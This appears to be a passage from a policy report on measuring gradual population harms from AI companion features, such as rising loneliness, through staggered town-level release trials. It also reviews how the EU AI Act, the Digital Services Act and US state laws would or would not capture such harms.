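Whether a detection limit of 0.08 SD is low enough depends on whether the harm spreads beyond users. Suppose 40% of adults in the release towns use the feature and each becomes 0.10 SD lonelier, as in the deactivation trial. Average loneliness in those towns rises by 0.04 SD, which the 200-town trial would probably miss. If users' friends lose as much company as the users do, the average rises by 0.08 SD, and the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting it. But one feature would probably affect loneliness less than all 36 services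 that the deactivation trial blocked.

A null result would also not rule out harm. If the estimate were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.055 to +0.055 SD. Among 250 million adults, a 0.055 SD rise in the average would put nearly 800,000 more people beyond 2 SD above the old average. The team should therefore report which effects the trial has ruled out instead of calling the feature safe.

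#### Travel, rival products and consent

Commuters and people with accounts registered elsewhere may use the feature in towns that don't have it. If they bring use in those towns to 5%, the gap in use shrinks from 40 percentage points to 35, and the trial needs about 260 towns to detect the same effect per user. Friendships between towns cause a similar problem, because a person in a comparison town may get fewer calls from a friend in a release town. Researchers can reduce both problems by randomising whole commuting areas, but a country has far fewer of those than towns. The French trial of job-search help had 235 local labour markets.

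Rival products could weaken the trial more. If 30% of people in the comparison towns use a competitor's version, the gap in use is only 10 percentage points, and the trial needs 16 times as many towns. It would also measure only the effect of adding one more companion where people already have others. Studying companions in general would require every large developer to follow the same release schedule. A public body would probably have to organise this, because competitors that agree among themselves to delay a product may break competition law.

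People can refuse an interview or choose not to use the feature, but they can't opt out of living among people who use it. That is also true of an ordinary launch, which involves no ethics review. A trial should still have an ethics review and a public announcement, even though the announcement may influence some interview answers. The developer should release protections for people in crisis everywhere at once, since delaying them could put people in danger.

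### What developers would have to share

The survey team would need the number of people using the feature in each town, by week and type of use. People's own reports can't replace these figures, because many don't know when they are using AI. The team would also need the date of each release, the version involved and the share of users who received it. Otherwise, it could mistake a change a developer makes mid-year for an effect of the feature.

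Developers could also let independent researchers survey their long-term holdout groups. If 2% of invited users answered, a developer would have to invite nearly 16 million people in total, or 1.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users, to get the 157,000 answers per group needed to detect an effect of 0.01 SD. The surveys would still miss non-users, and the results could mislead if the feature influenced who answered.

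A developer could provide this data without handing over conversations by publishing counts of users by town and leaving out towns with very few users. It could also add random noise to the counts using differential privacy, a method that makes each published figure almost equally likely whether or not any particular person is in the data. In a town of 50,000 adults, noise that typically moves the count by 10 changes the share of users by only 0.02 percentage points. Repeated releases weaken the protection, so weekly counts need more noise than a single annual one.

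More sensitive records could stay in a secure facility, and researchers could take out only summary results. A trusted third party could also match the records, as in the study of Facebook's launch at American colleges.

Developers have several reasons to refuse to share usage data or stagger the release of features. Data on usage by town would be valuable to competitors, and people may trust a chatbot less if its maker shares any data about them. A company that delays a popular feature in half the country may lose customers to one that doesn't. Evidence of harm could also be used in a lawsuit. The Centre for Future Generations complains that social media platforms tell courts the published research is inconclusive while withholding data that could settle the question. Some of these concerns are legitimate, but secure access to the data deals with most of the privacy risk, and a rule that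 applied to every large developer would remove the competitive disadvantage.

### Legal duties in December 2026

Developers in Europe and parts of the United States already have to look for or report some harms, but few of these duties fit harms that build up slowly and are small for each person.

#### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's special rules for "systemic risk" from general-purpose AI models may not cover a national rise in loneliness. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, says such a risk can involve negative effects on public health or "society as a whole" that could spread at scale, which describes rising loneliness well. But the risk must also be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and much less advanced chatbots can also keep people company.

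*Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the Act, supports a broader reading, because it treats systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the Act's code of practice favour a narrower reading. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of AI, and said they had assumed the duties would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

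The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must consider a long list of possible risks, including those to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over AI; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company could add loneliness to its own list, or leave it out on the grounds that it isn't specific to advanced models.

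Companies that sign the code must also monitor their models after release. Suggested methods include collecting feedback from users and supporting independent research. A trial across towns would fit these methods, but the code doesn't require one. It does require companies to give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, with some exceptions. Evaluators can use that access to test how a model behaves, but not to find out how many people in a town use it or how those people are doing.

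The code's incident reports are even less suited to gradual harm spread across many people. A company must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15 days. It must describe the victim or affected group, the approximate dates and the chain of events. Nobody could write such a report about a million people each becoming slightly lonelier over three years.

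#### Manipulation and its missing baseline

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only when an AI system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must be significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, and there must be a plausible causal link between the techniques and the harm.

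As Tappin points out, neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify what "otherwise" means. Suppose 30 of 100 people buy a worthless supplement after talking to a chatbot, while 15 would have bought it after talking to a more neutral version, 10 without any chatbot, and 35 after seeing ordinary advertisements. The chatbot caused 15 extra purchases compared with the neutral version and 20 compared with no chatbot, but prevented five compared with the advertisements. A court could find the same system harmful or helpful depending on which comparison it uses. A company in breach faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

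The ban can apply even if the developer meant no harm. The guidelines also count psychological and economic damage as significant harm, and take into account its severity and cumulative effects, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A long campaign of deception might therefore fall under the ban. A gradual loss of companionship or skill probably would not, because it can happen without a manipulative technique or a distorted decision.

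#### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a better fit. It sets stricter rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot to be classified this way. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so the stricter rules do not yet apply to ChatGPT.

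OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to minors, elections and users' physical and mental well-being, among other things, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. These risks don't have to be specific to advanced AI, as they do under the AI Act, so a slow rise in loneliness among users would count if someone measured it.

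It is less clear which parts of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users are only some of its European users, and that ordinary chat doesn't always involve searching the web. They argue that chat could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess. If chat doesn't count, the assessment could leave out the conversations most likely to affect loneliness.

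The DSA also lets approved outside researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers can use data that is publicly accessible on a service, but most chatbot conversations are private. Neither right lets researchers make OpenAI release a feature in some towns before others.

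How well this works depends on enforcement. Companies assess their own risks, and independent auditors check the companies' methods more than the risks themselves. According to the Centre for Future Generations, civil-society groups found that platforms played down risks in their first assessments and gave no verifiable evidence that their safeguards worked. Researchers' access to data has also been slow and contested. The researcher Katrin Weller considered the access helpful but imperfect in a September lecture, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). It is still unclear whether the law has improved outcomes.

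#### American state laws

American state legislatures considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026). Bernstein (2026) argues in *From Bans to Recalls* that most proposals address missing safeguards, such as those that would stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, rather than addictive design or a gradual loss of social skills.

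Laws on the most advanced models rely on reports of discrete incidents, so a slow harm would not trigger a report. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a death or injury caused by losing control of a model. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours.

Bernstein proposes treating AI companions more like medicines, with approval before sale and recalls afterwards. Trials before approval could identify products that directly harm their users, but would miss harms that appear only once most people use a product. Recalls could address those harms, but regulators would need population data to know when to order one.

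| Duty | Would a slow, diffuse harm register? |
|---|---|
| AI Act: systemic risk | Only on a broad reading of the definition |
| AI Act code: incident reports | No |
| AI Act: ban on manipulation | Probably not |
| DSA: risk assessment | Yes, if someone measures it |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: incident reports | No |

### The case against monitoring

The survey itself would be cheap for a government. At an assumed $50 an interview, two rounds would cost $1 million in 200 towns and $5.4 million in 1,076 towns. The time people lose when a useful product is delayed could be worth much more. If a feature would save each of a million people in the comparison towns ten minutes a week, holding it back for a year would lose them 8.7 million hours in total.

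Monitoring would also produce false alarms. Suppose governments test 1,000 features. Fifty cause a harm that the trials have an 80% chance of detecting, and the other 950 have no effect. The trials would flag 40 of the harmful features but also about 24 harmless ones, so more than a third of the alarms would be false. Repeating each trial that raised an alarm would clear nearly all of those harmless features, but it would also miss another eight harmful ones and delay a decision by at least a year.

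Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* warns that general-purpose chatbots change so quickly that safety findings soon go out of date. A year-long trial is therefore better suited to testing a lasting design choice, such as whether a chatbot remembers past conversations, than to testing a particular model. The effect of that design choice may still differ in the next version.

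The most serious objection is that a government could misuse the information. A database of who uses chatbots, what they discuss and how they feel would be useful to a police force or a ruling party. People might stop asking chatbots about an illness or a political movement if they thought officials could find out. If trust or political opinion were measured too, a government could label a loss of trust in its own ministers as a harm caused by AI. An independent statistics office could reduce these risks by collecting only counts of users by town and keeping survey answers from ministers and developers, but researchers would then have less of the detail they need to work out how a harm arises.
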